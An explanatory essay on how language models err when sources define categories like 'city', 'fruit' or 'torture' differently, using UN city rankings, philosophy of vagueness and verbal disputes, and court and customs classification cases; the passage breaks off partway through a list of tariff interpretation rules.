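# Language model errors that come from inconsistently defined categories

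## What does it mean for sources to define a category differently?

Terms such as "city", "vegetable" and "open source" cover different things in different countries, trades and professions, so a language model's answer can be right by one group's usage and wrong by another's. An answer that doesn't specify which group's usage it follows can mislead a reader even when every figure in it is genuine.

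### The world's largest city

Two successive United Nations reports rank different cities as the world's largest. *World Urbanization Prospects* (2019), the 2018 revision of the series, ranks Tokyo first with an estimated 37.5 million people and Delhi second with 28.5 million. It ranks Jakarta, the capital of Indonesia, 30th with 10.5 million. The next revision, *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), ranks Jakarta first with 41.9 million, followed by Dhaka in Bangladesh with 36.6 million and Tokyo with 33.4 million.

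Jakarta's reported population quadrupled in seven years mainly because the definition of "city" changed. For the 2018 revision, UN statisticians mostly used each government's own definition. In 91 countries that was the "city proper", the area inside the administrative boundary. In 74 it was the "urban agglomeration", a continuous stretch of land inhabited at urban density. Another 13 used the "metropolitan area", which adds thinly settled surroundings with strong economic and social ties to the centre. Most of the rest mixed these definitions, using one for the capital and another for other cities. The United Nations preferred the two wider definitions but used administrative boundaries where it lacked the data for them.

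For 2025, the United Nations applied one definition of a city everywhere, which it sets out in *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). It divides the map into one-kilometre squares, joins neighbouring squares that have at least 1,500 inhabitants per square kilometre, and calls the cluster a city if at least 50,000 people live in it. Municipal borders don't affect the result, so Jakarta gained a belt of crowded adjoining communities that official Indonesian figures leave out. According to The Star's *Greater Jakarta becomes world's most populous megacity* (2025), Statistics Indonesia, the national statistical office, still counts only around 12 million registered residents in the capital.

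A category is a class of things that a word picks out. Its definition is the rule, written or customary, that settles what falls inside the class, and its boundary is the line between what the rule includes and what it excludes. The sources all treat Jakarta as a city, but they differ on which places are part of it. The 2018 tables listed neighboring Bekasi separately, with 3.2 million people, while the 2025 grid does not use the border between the two. Even a careful census could not show which treatment of Bekasi is correct, because the two treatments do not differ about how many people live there.

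If one instead counts everyone inside the administrative boundary, Chongqing, in southwest China, ranks first. It had 32 million permanent residents in 2025, according to the Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *NEW ERA NEW JOURNEY NEW CHONGQING*. But the municipality covers 82,400 square kilometres, according to the same government's *Overview* (2026), which makes it about as large as Austria. Its density is therefore below 400 people per square kilometre, roughly a quarter of the UN's threshold for a city. A Chinese city in the administrative sense often includes a large area of countryside around an urban core. City Population, a website that compiles official counts, lists 9.8 million of Chongqing's 32.1 million people in the 2020 census as rural and puts the main city within the municipality at 9.6 million. The UN's 2018 figure was 14.8 million, which placed Chongqing 14th. Under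 the 2025 rule, Chongqing is not among China's four cities of 10 million or more. Depending on how the city is defined, its population can be given as 32 million, 15 million or a little under 10 million without any counting error.

Jakarta has also grown, which makes the change of definition easy to miss. Axios' *This "megacity" has overtaken Tokyo to become the world's largest city* (2025) presented the new ranking as Jakarta overtaking Tokyo. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Jakarta is the world's largest city with 42 million inhabitants* went further and reported a population surge since the 2018 ranking. The UN's own figures make it possible to separate growth from redefinition by holding one constant while the other varies.

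| Year and definition | Tokyo | Jakarta |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, common definition | 30.3 million | 25.6 million |
| 2018, country-specific definitions | 37.5 million | 10.5 million |
| 2025, country-specific definitions (projected in 2018) | 37 million | 12 million |
| 2025, common definition | 33.4 million | 41.9 million |

Switching definitions while keeping the year at 2025 adds 30 million people to Jakarta and removes about 4 million from Tokyo, probably because Tokyo's older figure included lower-density surroundings. Under the country-specific definitions, Jakarta gains about 1.5 million people over the seven years and Tokyo stays comfortably first. By this calculation, redefinition accounts for about 95 per cent of Jakarta's apparent growth. The exact share depends on which boundary is used to measure growth. Within the wider boundary, Jakarta grew by about 2 per cent a year between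 2000 and 2025. At that rate, it would gain about 5 million people over seven years, and redefinition would explain a little over 80 per cent of the increase. The 12 million figure is also a projection rather than a count, though it is close to the Indonesian office's own number.

Jakarta did overtake Tokyo under the newer, common definition, but probably not recently. If both cities grew steadily between their 2000 and 2025 figures, Jakarta passed Tokyo around 2011, so it was already larger when the UN ranked Tokyo first in 2018. Tokyo is still larger under the older definitions.

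The common definition is better for comparing countries, which is why the UN adopted it, but that doesn't make the other definitions mistakes. The UN acknowledges that different questions may need different definitions: the municipal boundary may work best for administration, and the wider metropolitan region for jobs and housing. The UN also warns that where population data are coarse and densities are high, the common definition may merge separate places. Its example is the "city" that includes Hajipur in India, which appears to combine several distinct cities and towns. A definition is admissible if people actually use it and the question, as asked, doesn't rule it out, and "What is the world's largest city?" rules out none of the definitions above.

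### Ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts

Two or more sources have a definitional disagreement when they use the same word with different boundaries. They can then classify the same thing differently even if they agree on every fact about it. According to the UN's 2018 metadata, Argentina counts localities with 2,000 or more inhabitants as urban, while Benin requires at least 10,000. A settlement of 5,000 people is therefore urban under Argentina's rule and rural under Benin's, and more information about the settlement would not resolve the difference.

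People easily confuse differing definitions with ambiguity, where a word has separate meanings, as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. The administrative and statistical definitions of "city" are alternative ways to decide what counts as a city, so anyone ranking cities has to choose one, though for some purposes it does no harm to call the word ambiguous. Ambiguity is also easier to spot, because the surrounding words usually show which meaning is intended, whereas a sentence about Jakarta's population reads equally well under either definition.

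Vagueness differs from definitional disagreement but often leads to it. "Crowded" has one meaning with an unclear boundary: a train with three passengers is not crowded, a train with people pressed against the doors is, and no particular passenger makes the difference. Everyday speech also leaves the boundary of a city unclear. A statistician who must publish a population figure has to choose a cut-off, and a colleague in another country, with other purposes and data, chooses a different one. Both rules are precise, but the statisticians disagree about where the boundary should go. It would be a mistake to report this disagreement as uncertainty about the population, as if the true figure for Jakarta lay somewhere between 12 and 42 million.

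Some disputes survive even when everyone has stated a definition. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described them in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), with art, social justice and democracy among the examples. These words carry a value judgement. Most speakers who call a country a democracy are crediting it with an achievement. Gallie listed several parts of that achievement: the power of citizens to choose and remove governments, equal access to political office, and active participation in public life. People weigh the parts differently, know that others do too, and defend their own weighting with reasons. Gallie thought such disputes were genuine, even though argument may never settle them. He held that all sides trace their usage to a common model, which for democracy is a long tradition of demands and revolts against inequality, and that each side claims to be its best continuation.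 This was his answer to the objection that the parties are using one word for different things, which would make the dispute a case of ambiguity.

Unlike in the city case, clarifying the definitions does not settle this kind of disagreement. Once two demographers learn that one is using the municipal boundary and the other the grid, they can agree on both numbers. If a government's critic and its defender learn that they mean different things by "democracy", they have only identified what they disagree about. The critic still thinks that the defender has applied a word of praise to something that does not deserve it. In practice there is no sharp line between the types, because a technical category can acquire prestige, or money can come to depend on it, and then people start arguing over its boundary too.

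### How a language model learns what a word covers

A language model learns how people use words from a very large body of text, rather than starting with a dictionary. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to reflect which words appear together, in what order, and on what subjects. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it replies to questions instead of merely continuing a text.

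Training a language model to predict text is a good way to teach it usage, including written definitions. A model may well be able to recite the UN's density threshold for a city, 1,500 people per square kilometre. But this training does not tie a claim to the definition behind it. For years, articles, quizzes and travel guides repeated that Tokyo was the world's largest city, and hardly any of them added "counting by country-specific definitions". Training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so it does not reward the model for adding the qualification they left out.

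Retrieval-augmented generation supplements what a model learned in training with documents found when a question comes in. A search program looks through a collection of texts, or the web, for passages that match the question and gives the best matches to the model, which can draw on them and cite them in its answer. This helps a great deal with recent events. A model whose training ended before November 2025 can still report the new ranking. However, the program selects passages for their relevance to the question, and a passage naming Tokyo as the largest city is as relevant as one naming Jakarta. The rule that would explain the difference may be somewhere else. In the 2018 revision, the United Nations explained its criteria for cities some seventy pages before the table that ranks them. Many retrieval systems cut documents into short passages before searching them, so the model can easily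 receive the ranking without the rule.

Hallucination usually means output that states something false or unsupported as if it were true, although researchers define the term in several ways. A model hallucinates in this sense if it says Tokyo has 52 million inhabitants or cites a UN study that does not exist. The phrase "Tokyo, with about 37 million people" is not a hallucination in this sense, because the figure comes from a table in a real publication.

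The difference becomes clear when a user checks a claim. The standard advice is to look up the source, which works for ordinary errors such as invented or garbled facts. For example, the United Nations (2025) press release for the new ranking gave Dhaka "almost 40 million" people, but the report gives 36.6 million. Axios and Il Sole 24 Ore both placed Jakarta 33rd in 2018, but the UN's table has it 30th.

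Suppose an official in Jakarta's city government asks a chatbot how many people the city has to supply with water. The chatbot answers 42 million and links to a UN report that does give that figure for Jakarta. But the figure is about three and a half times the number of registered residents in the territory the city government runs. An official who hasn't thought to check where the UN draws Jakarta's boundary may find nothing on the cited page to alert them to the difference.

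Suppose a student wants to know how fast Jakarta is growing. A model finds populations of 10.5 million for 2018 and 41.9 million for 2025, and calculates a growth rate of nearly 22 per cent a year. The student finds both numbers in United Nations publications and confirms the arithmetic, but the two numbers use different definitions of the city. Measured with one definition throughout, the rate since 2000 is about 2 per cent a year.

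## How can a definitional error be told from a factual one?

The official and the student both formed a wrong idea of Jakarta, although every figure they started from appears in a UN publication. Whether the chatbot hallucinated depends on the definition, and researchers define "hallucination" differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

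### Measuring an answer against a reference world

Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state what they are checking an answer against. Their scheme has four parts. A reference world model, W, describes what is true for the task. Formally, it consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of the interaction, and rules for which states and histories can go together. A view function, V, specifies which parts of that world the model has access to: a whole document, a few retrieved passages, or nothing beyond what it learned in training. A conflict policy, P, specifies which source takes precedence when two disagree. A truth function, T, takes a single claim from the answer and, given W and P, returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The answer contains a hallucination if T returns "false" for at least one of its claims.

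In one worked example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the system retrieves a page stating that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. If the policy is that retrieved pages override everything else, the claim about the capital is false, so the answer contains a hallucination. The claim about the population is unknown because no document gives a figure.

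The scheme has no separate place for definitions, but T cannot return a value for "Tokyo is the world's largest city" without a definition of a city. That definition becomes part of W, even if the evaluator doesn't notice choosing it. An evaluator who takes the UN's 2025 tables as the reference world also adopts their definition, which relies on a grid of one-kilometre squares. Jakarta is the largest city in those tables, so the claim about Tokyo is false and counts as a hallucination. If the evaluator uses the 2018 revision instead, Tokyo is the largest and the claim is true, without any change in where people live.

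If both reports are in W, the conflict policy has to choose between them. Preferring the newer document works well for facts that change, such as who holds an office, but here it would treat a change in the UN's rule as a change in Tokyo. Returning "unknown" is no better, because that answer fits cases where a fact is missing, such as Freedonia's population, which no document gives. Someone with both UN reports isn't missing any fact that would decide between Tokyo and Jakarta.

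An evaluator is sometimes right to fix one definition. If a user asks for a summary of the 2025 report, the summary should name Jakarta, and "Tokyo" would be a mistake. Fixing a definition becomes a problem when the question is open and the evaluator chooses a definition for the user without saying so.

Liu and colleagues do at least ask benchmark designers to state W, V and P, which would make most such choices explicit. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a less flexible definition. It assumes a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the function's for at least one input. The function must give one answer to "What is the world's largest city?", but it has no place to record which definition of "largest city" makes that answer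 correct.

Liu and colleagues also propose testing models in artificial worlds that the evaluator can specify completely, such as a chess position. If a model says that White can capture the black queen in one move, and a pawn is in the way, a program can mark the claim false. This should measure factual errors well, but it would miss definitional ones, because the rules of chess give "capture" the same meaning for everyone.

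### Checking a claim under each definition

An evaluator can tell the two apart without picking a definition by listing the admissible definitions and evaluating the claim under each one, with the facts held fixed. If the claim is true under every definition, it is correct as stated. If it is false under every definition, it is a factual error. If the results are mixed, the claim's truth depends on the definition, and a model that states it without qualification has made a definitional error.

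The logic comes from the philosopher Kit Fine's work on vague words. Sentences about borderline cases seem neither true nor false, and *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) shows that if we give them a third value, "indefinite", the values of the parts don't always determine the value of a longer sentence. Suppose a blob's colour is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" also joins two indefinite sentences, but the whole is indefinite.

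Fine's solution, which philosophers call supervaluationism, was to consider every admissible way of making the words completely precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Every way of making "pink" and "red" precise puts the blob on one side of the line between them, so "the blob is pink and red" is false. Some ways of making the words precise make the blob both pink and small, and others do not, so "the blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false.

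"City" differs slightly because its competing definitions are already precise. Fine also applied the same rule to ambiguous sentences, so "John went to the bank" is true if it is true for both kinds of bank. The definitions of "city" resemble the meanings of "bank" because they can be listed, whereas there may be infinitely many ways to make "red" precise. The test therefore doesn't depend on supervaluationism being the right theory of vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* treats supervaluationism as one of several rival theories, and also discusses a challenge Fine raised in 2020 to the idea that borderline cases are logically possible.

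The table below applies the test to six answers to the largest-city question, taking "largest" to mean the most people in 2025.

| Answer | Country-specific definitions | Common grid definition | Administrative boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tokyo" | True | False | False | Depends on definition |
| "Jakarta" | False | True | False | Depends on definition |
| "Chongqing" | False | False | True | Depends on definition |
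| "Paris" | False | False | False | Factual error |
| "Tokyo, with 42 million" | False: Tokyo is first, with 37 million | False: Tokyo has 33.4 million | False: Chongqing is first | Factual error |
| "Tokyo is the largest; Jakarta has 42 million" | Only the first half is true | Only the second half is true | Neither half is true | False under every definition |

"Tokyo, with 42 million" pairs the city that ranks first under one definition with another city's population. No boundary in the table gives Tokyo that many people.

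The final row has the same structure as "pink and red". Each half is true under some definition, but no single definition makes both halves true. Liu and colleagues' method would catch this because it checks every claim in an answer against the same reference world, where at least one half would fail. A fact-checker who looked up each half separately, and accepted any reputable page that supported it, would pass the whole sentence.

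Some claims stay true whichever definition is used. "The world's largest city is in Asia" is true in all three columns, although the largest city is different in each. Fine noticed the same pattern in "Herbert is bald or Herbert is not bald", which is true wherever one draws the line for "bald", although which half is true depends on the line. A model's answer can include such claims without qualification even when it is unclear which definition the user has in mind.

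The data needed to check a claim under a particular definition may also be missing. Ranking cities everywhere by metropolitan area would make a reasonable fourth column, but the UN's 2018 tables can't fill it because the UN lacked data for some countries, so the right entry is "unknown". Strictly speaking, with one entry unknown, a claim can't be shown to be true under every definition or false under every definition. Common sense can often fill the gap. For example, a claim that Paris has 30 million people can be marked false without the missing data, because nobody draws the city's boundary that widely.

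### Four ways to go wrong with a definition

The most common fault is probably not stating which definition is used. For example, the answer "Tokyo" is correct under one definition but incomplete without it. Adding "by countries' own definitions" fixes this.

A blend uses different definitions in different parts of one answer or calculation. "Tokyo is the largest; Jakarta has 42 million" is a blend, and so is the student's growth rate of 22 per cent a year. The test classes blends as factual errors because no single definition makes the whole answer true. Unlike "Paris", though, the Tokyo sentence becomes true if the model says that Tokyo is the largest city by countries' own definitions and that Jakarta has 42 million people by the UN's common one. An answer that fails the test is therefore worth checking again, with the definition allowed to vary from claim to claim. If every claim now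 passes, the answer is a blend. Naming the definitions does not correct a blended calculation, however. The student's two population figures would each pass the second check, but the growth rate would still be wrong, and the student would have to recalculate it from figures that share a definition.

A model can also attribute a real definition to the wrong body. In "Statistics Indonesia counts 42 million people in Jakarta", the figure is real and based on a real definition, but Statistics Indonesia counts only about 12 million registered residents. Such a mistake can have worse consequences than confusion about the size of a city. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) compares two definitions of torture. The United Nations defines it as any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The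 US Justice Department formerly counted only pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. A model that attributed the Justice Department's threshold to the UN would make the international standard look far more permissive than it is.

A model's answer can contain an invented definition, for example that the UN calls a place a city once it has 100,000 residents and an elected mayor, which is not the UN's rule. Invented definitions are hard to catch because they look like the qualifications a careful answer would include.

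Misattributing or inventing a definition is a factual error about definitions. The UN's rule is on record, so a false statement about what it requires is false whichever definition of "city" one prefers. One can check the statement by reading the rule. Customary definitions are harder to check because there may be no text to read, and the evidence then has to come from how people use the word.

Naming a source can turn a definitional error into a factual one. Whether "Tokyo is the largest city" is true depends on how "city" is defined, but "the latest UN ranking puts Tokyo first" is now false. A model whose training ended before the ranking changed in November 2025 might produce either sentence without having compared definitions, so the test can classify the claims but can't show why the model made them.

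### Banning the disputed word

Another way to detect a definitional disagreement doesn't require a list of definitions. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. To test for this, he proposes banning the word and having the parties look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If they can't find one, the dispute was verbal; otherwise, it was at least partly about something else.

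People who argue over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet generally agree on the facts about Pluto, so they would find it much harder to continue the argument without the word "planet".

One source gives Jakarta 42 million people and another gives it 12 million. Banning the word "city" doesn't resolve the disagreement, because "Jakarta has 42 million people" doesn't contain it. The sources use "Jakarta" for different areas, so that name has to be banned too, and Chalmers allows for repeating the procedure with further words. One side then says that 42 million people live in a particular cluster of densely populated squares, and the other says that about 12 million people are registered inside a particular administrative boundary. These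 claims don't conflict. The UN's press release and its report also give different figures for Dhaka, but both figures describe the same cluster in the same year. The disagreement therefore remains after the words are banned, and at least one figure is wrong.

Disputes can also be partly verbal. Jakarta's apparent growth since 2018 comes mostly from a change of definition, but some of it is real. Chalmers also points out that agreement can be merely verbal. Officials in Argentina and Benin would both call a town of 12,000 people urban, although their thresholds are far apart. A fact-checker who sees the same sentence in an answer and a source might easily mistake that for full agreement.

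The method works for customary categories where the table would be hard to fill in, because nobody has to state a definition. Chalmers's example is Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish while accepting from the naturalist Linnaeus that it has lungs and warm blood. A reader can see that the two men agree about whales without a worked-out definition of "fish" from either. But the method was made for people who can respond, so a checker comparing two documents has to guess which restatements their writers would accept. The method can also fail where a language has no other words for the point at issue, which Chalmers thinks may happen with very basic terms such as "good".

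### When the choice of definition is the dispute

Chalmers thinks verbal disputes can matter. He notes that the meaning of "murder" or "marriage" can decide a legal case, and that whether a community calls an act "torture" can change how people regard it. But when nobody cares mainly about the word, he thinks it best to separate the meanings, perhaps as "city-1" and "city-2", and move on.

Plunkett and Sundell argue that a dispute over a word can be a real disagreement. They describe a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides knew how fast the horse was and which races it had won. Only one side used "athlete" in a sense that included animals, so each said something true in its own sense. They still disagreed, because calling someone an athlete is a way of giving credit, and they had different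 views about who should get it. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers argue about how to use a word by using it, often without noticing that they are doing so.

The answer depends on what counts as a remaining disagreement once people stop using the disputed word. People who have stopped saying "planet" could still disagree about whether astronomers should use terms in whatever way is most useful to science. Chalmers sets such disagreements aside because they affect the question about Pluto only through a decision about the word. Plunkett and Sundell hold that this decision can be substantive and that one side can be wrong about it. If a chef and a plant biologist argue in a biology class over whether a tomato is a fruit, both may be speaking truly in their own sense of the word, but the biologist's definition suits the class better because it groups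 things that belong together in nature.

They also reject the idea that a dispute must be empty if paraphrasing makes it disappear. Someone who argues in public that waterboarding is torture has good reason to refuse "torture-1" as a substitute, because the ordinary word carries the public's condemnation. An opponent who denies it may be correctly applying the Justice Department's old threshold, but by using the word this way, the opponent also conveys that the threshold is suitable for judging how to treat prisoners.

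Marques disputes this account of arguments about values in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (2017), arguing that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute of that kind. The error test works whoever is right, because the two sides will still disagree after learning that waterboarding falls under one definition and perhaps not under the other, whether they are arguing about "torture" or about what interrogators may do to prisoners.

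"It depends on the definition" answers some questions much better than others. If a user asks which city is the largest, there is little to add once they know which city comes first under each definition. But the same reply to the question of whether waterboarding is torture can be accurate and still favour one side, because it presents as an ordinary option a definition that the other side thinks nobody should use.

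### Who decides which definitions count?

The test depends on which definitions count as admissible, but Fine takes admissibility as a starting point without defining it further, and he allows that the word "admissible" may itself be vague. The rule that a definition must be in real use, and that the question must not exclude it, is more concrete, but it still leaves to judgement how many people have to use a definition, and how recently. The Justice Department's old definition of torture is essential in an answer about what the department's lawyers once permitted, but doesn't belong in one about what the law now requires.

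In practice, whoever writes the evaluation decides by choosing which definitions to accept, and this gives them a good deal of power over the result. Adding a definition can turn a true claim or a factual error into one that depends on the definition, but never the reverse. An evaluator who wants a model to look accurate can therefore keep adding definitions until few factual errors remain. They could even defend "Paris" as the largest city by defining "largest" as having the greatest cultural influence.

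The best protection is for evaluators to fix the list of accepted definitions before they see the model's answers, and to give evidence for each one, such as a statistical office, a law or a profession that uses it for this purpose. A definition that somebody thought of only after the model had answered "Paris" would fail both requirements. Some cases will still be hard, particularly where a small group uses a word in its own way, but others will be able to challenge the evaluator's choices.

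An answer with a mixed result is still a definitional error, and an evaluation that counted it as correct would be too lenient. Fine held that anyone who asserts an ambiguous sentence asserts each of its meanings, and on that view a model that answers only "Tokyo" claims far too much. That seems harsh for ordinary speech, where people usually have one meaning in mind. But even on a more generous view, a reader can't tell from the word "Tokyo" alone which meaning was intended.

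The user's purpose can narrow the list of definitions to one. The official in Jakarta wanted to know how many people the city government has to supply with water, which rules out a boundary that runs far beyond the government's territory. The figure of 42 million is wrong under every remaining definition, so by the test it is a factual error. It is also a definitional error, because the figure is right for a wider area than the official meant. The definitional label is more useful to whoever has to fix the system, because the model needs a different boundary, and a better source for the same figure would not help.

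## Why do courts and customs authorities classify the same thing differently?

Courts and customs authorities often classify the same thing differently because they apply rules that legislators wrote for different purposes. They can also disagree about a single rule when its wording doesn't settle the case. When a crate of tomatoes reaches a port, for example, the importer either owes duty or doesn't, so the customs officer has to choose a definition. An importer who disagrees with that choice can ask a court to choose another.

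### Three rules for the tomato

In spring 1886, John Nix imported tomatoes from the West Indies through the port of New York. The tariff act of 1883 put a 10 per cent duty on vegetables and let fruit in free. Edward Hedden, who collected duties at the port, charged Nix the vegetable duty. Nix paid under protest and sued for a refund. The US Supreme Court ruled for Hedden in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893, reproduced on FindLaw).

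Justice Horace Gray first considered whether merchants used "fruit" and "vegetable" in some special sense. Two witnesses with thirty years in the trade had testified that they didn't, so Gray held that the words had their ordinary meaning, which judges are supposed to know without evidence. Nix's lawyer had read out dictionary definitions of a fruit as the part of a plant that contains the seed, but Gray allowed dictionaries only as an aid to a judge's memory. He agreed that tomatoes are fruit to a botanist, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But people who buy and sell food call all of these vegetables, and eat them at dinner with the soup, fish or meat, not as dessert.

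Gray's description of how Americans talked is convincing, although he relied almost entirely on his own knowledge of the language. (A few American judges have recently consulted chatbots about ordinary meaning as well.) He did not ask why Congress would tax vegetables and exempt fruit. Import duties raise revenue and protect domestic growers, and neither aim has much to do with whether people eat tomatoes at dinner or for dessert. Gray argued that because Congress had written the act in everyday language, who paid the duty depended on the everyday meaning of its words.

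By contrast, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/113/EC* (2001) counts tomatoes as fruit, along with carrots, sweet potatoes, cucumbers and the edible part of rhubarb stalks. The directive sets common standards for jam, because differences between national rules could mislead shoppers and make competition unfair. It generally required a kilogram of jam to contain at least 350 grams of fruit, and producers of tomato jam could count the tomatoes towards that minimum. A 2024 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, raised the general minimum to 450 grams from June 2026 but did not change the tomato clause.

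Botanists call the tomato a berry, meaning a fleshy fruit that develops from the ovary of one flower and holds its seeds in the flesh, without a stone. Grapes and bananas are also berries by this definition, but strawberries are not. Botanists use the definition to compare how plants form their fruit, so how people eat or tax the fruit is irrelevant.

The jam directive counts carrots as fruit because people make jam from them, and the clause that lists them begins "for the purposes of this Directive". Botanists classify a carrot as a root, so a split between botanists and cooks does not explain why the directive and the Supreme Court classify things differently.

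By the test in the previous section, whether "a tomato is a fruit" is true depends on the definition, while "a tomato was a fruit for US import duty in 1893" is a factual error. Modern tariffs avoid Nix's argument by giving the tomato its own heading, 07.02, so an importer doesn't have to prove whether it is a fruit or a vegetable.

### Cakes, biscuits and mutants

The United Kingdom charges no value added tax (VAT) on most food, including chocolate-covered cakes, but it taxes chocolate-covered biscuits at the standard rate. That rate rose from 15 to 17.5 per cent in April 1991, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament (2003). In 1991, a VAT tribunal had to decide whether Jaffa Cakes, which are small discs of sponge topped with orange jelly and chocolate, were cakes or biscuits. At the new rate, the tax on biscuits would add 17.5 pence to a packet costing £1 before tax.

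The tax authority had accepted since the start of VAT that Jaffa Cakes were cakes, but it came to doubt this and reversed its view. United Biscuits, which made them under the McVitie's name, appealed. *VFOOD6260*, a page in the manual of HMRC, the present UK tax authority, lists what the tribunal considered. Jaffa Cakes were the size of biscuits, came in similar packets, and usually sat with biscuits in shops. People ate them with their fingers, as a snack. But their batter of egg, flour and sugar was the same as for a traditional sponge, their texture was soft, and the sponge made up a substantial part of each one. They also went hard when stale, as cake does, whereas biscuits go soft. The tribunal gave the name little weight. It concluded that Jaffa Cakes had enough of the characteristics of cake, so they stayed untaxed.

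In an earlier case about Chocolate Dundees, a shortcake with a chocolate base, the tribunal found nothing to suggest a cake and ruled that they were biscuits. HMRC concedes in its manual that neither "cake" nor "biscuit" has a generally accepted definition. Elsewhere in its guidance, it accepts that a product with features of two categories can go in the one where it has "sufficient characteristics to qualify". This test doesn't settle the matter when a product has enough features of both, so the tribunal has to weigh the features against one another without a rule for how much each counts.

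Classification disputes can involve large sums. Taxation's *Sweet victory for M&S in VAT case* (2008) reports that Marks and Spencer fought for 12 years over VAT on its chocolate teacakes. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that the retailer was entitled in principle to a £3.5 million refund because the teacakes were cakes, but left the final judgment to the British courts.

American judges faced a similar problem with superhero figures. In 1994 Toy Biz imported plastic figures from the X-Men, Spider-Man and Fantastic Four comics. The US Customs Service classified them as dolls, which carried a duty of 12 per cent. Toy Biz argued that they were toys representing "non-human creatures", which carried a duty of 6.8 per cent.

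In *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003), the U.S. Court of International Trade had to decide whether action figures such as Wolverine were dolls or toys. The tariff heading for dolls covered "dolls representing only human beings". Customs pointed to the figures' heads, hair, muscles, clothes and even nationalities, and argued that a few claws or robotic arms didn't stop them from being human. Judge Judith Barzilay disagreed. The explanatory notes put angels, robots and devils among the other toys even when they look mostly human, so "representing" had to mean more than "resembling". She considered whether each figure had non-human features, such as Wolverine's claws, but also how the public knew the character and what the packaging said. Most of the figures were mutants in the stories and on the box, so she ruled that they were toys.

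The reasoning works well for Wolverine but less well for Kingpin, a villain who looks like a large man in a suit. Barzilay acknowledged that nothing in the story gives him superhuman powers and that a doll can be a caricature. She still classified him as a non-human creature because of his odd proportions and the fantastic story he belongs to. A different judge could easily have called him a doll. By 2002 the United States no longer charged duty on dolls or other toys, so Barzilay noted that her decision might matter only for past imports.

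### Open texture

Legislators can't prevent these disputes by writing better definitions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart traced the difficulty to two limits of people who make rules. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are partly unsettled. Whoever wrote the park rule presumably wanted peace and quiet, but may never have considered whether to give up some of it for a child in an electric toy car. An official who encounters the toy car has to make that choice for the first time, and can't settle it by studying the word "vehicle" more closely.

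Hart called this "open texture", a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In "Verifiability" (1945), Waismann imagined a creature that looks like a cat but grows gigantic, or comes back to life after dying. People who use the word "cat" every day without trouble have no rule for what to call it. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can remove by agreeing on a cut-off, such as a number of grains for a "heap". Even "gold", which seems exact, has open texture, because chemists might find a metal that passes every test for gold but emits an unknown kind of radiation. They could amend the definition to cover that metal, but they could never provide for every surprise.

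Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected in 1958 that even Hart's easy cases depend on the purpose of the rule. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule keeps it out. In Fuller's view, officials must consider a rule's purpose even when the meaning of its words seems clear.

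A rule's purpose is less useful for classifying things when nobody can say what that purpose is. It's hard to think of a reason for taxing chocolate biscuits but not chocolate cakes that would also settle whether a Jaffa Cake is a biscuit or a cake. The same problem arises with charging higher duty on dolls than on robots.

Open texture doesn't explain every disagreement. Tomatoes were already familiar in 1893, and the argument was over which of two familiar definitions the tariff used. The X-Men case is closer to Hart's toy car, because a heading about human beings gives little guidance on fictional people with nonhuman features such as claws. Customs authorities deal with new products partly by rewriting the headings. In 2022, for example, they gave flat-panel display modules their own heading. Before that, people could dispute whether a phone screen was just a phone part.

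### From a product to a tariff code

Most customs authorities now use the same list of goods, the Harmonized System. The World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body, maintains it. According to *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), more than 200 customs administrations apply it, and it has roughly 5,000 groups of goods. In the code 3919.90, the first two digits stand for the chapter on plastics, the first four for the heading for self-adhesive plastic sheets and film, and all six for a subheading within that heading.

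Customs officials choose a code by applying the six General Rules of Interpretation in order, moving to a later rule only if the earlier ones do not settle the code.

1. Start with the wording of the headings and the legal notes to each section and chapter. The titles of chapters are only there for convenience and have no legal force.
2. Treat an unfinished or unassembled article as the complete one if it already has its essential character. A boxed bicycle that the buyer has to put together is still a bicycle. A heading that names a material also covers mixtures containing it, which can bring a product under several headings at once.
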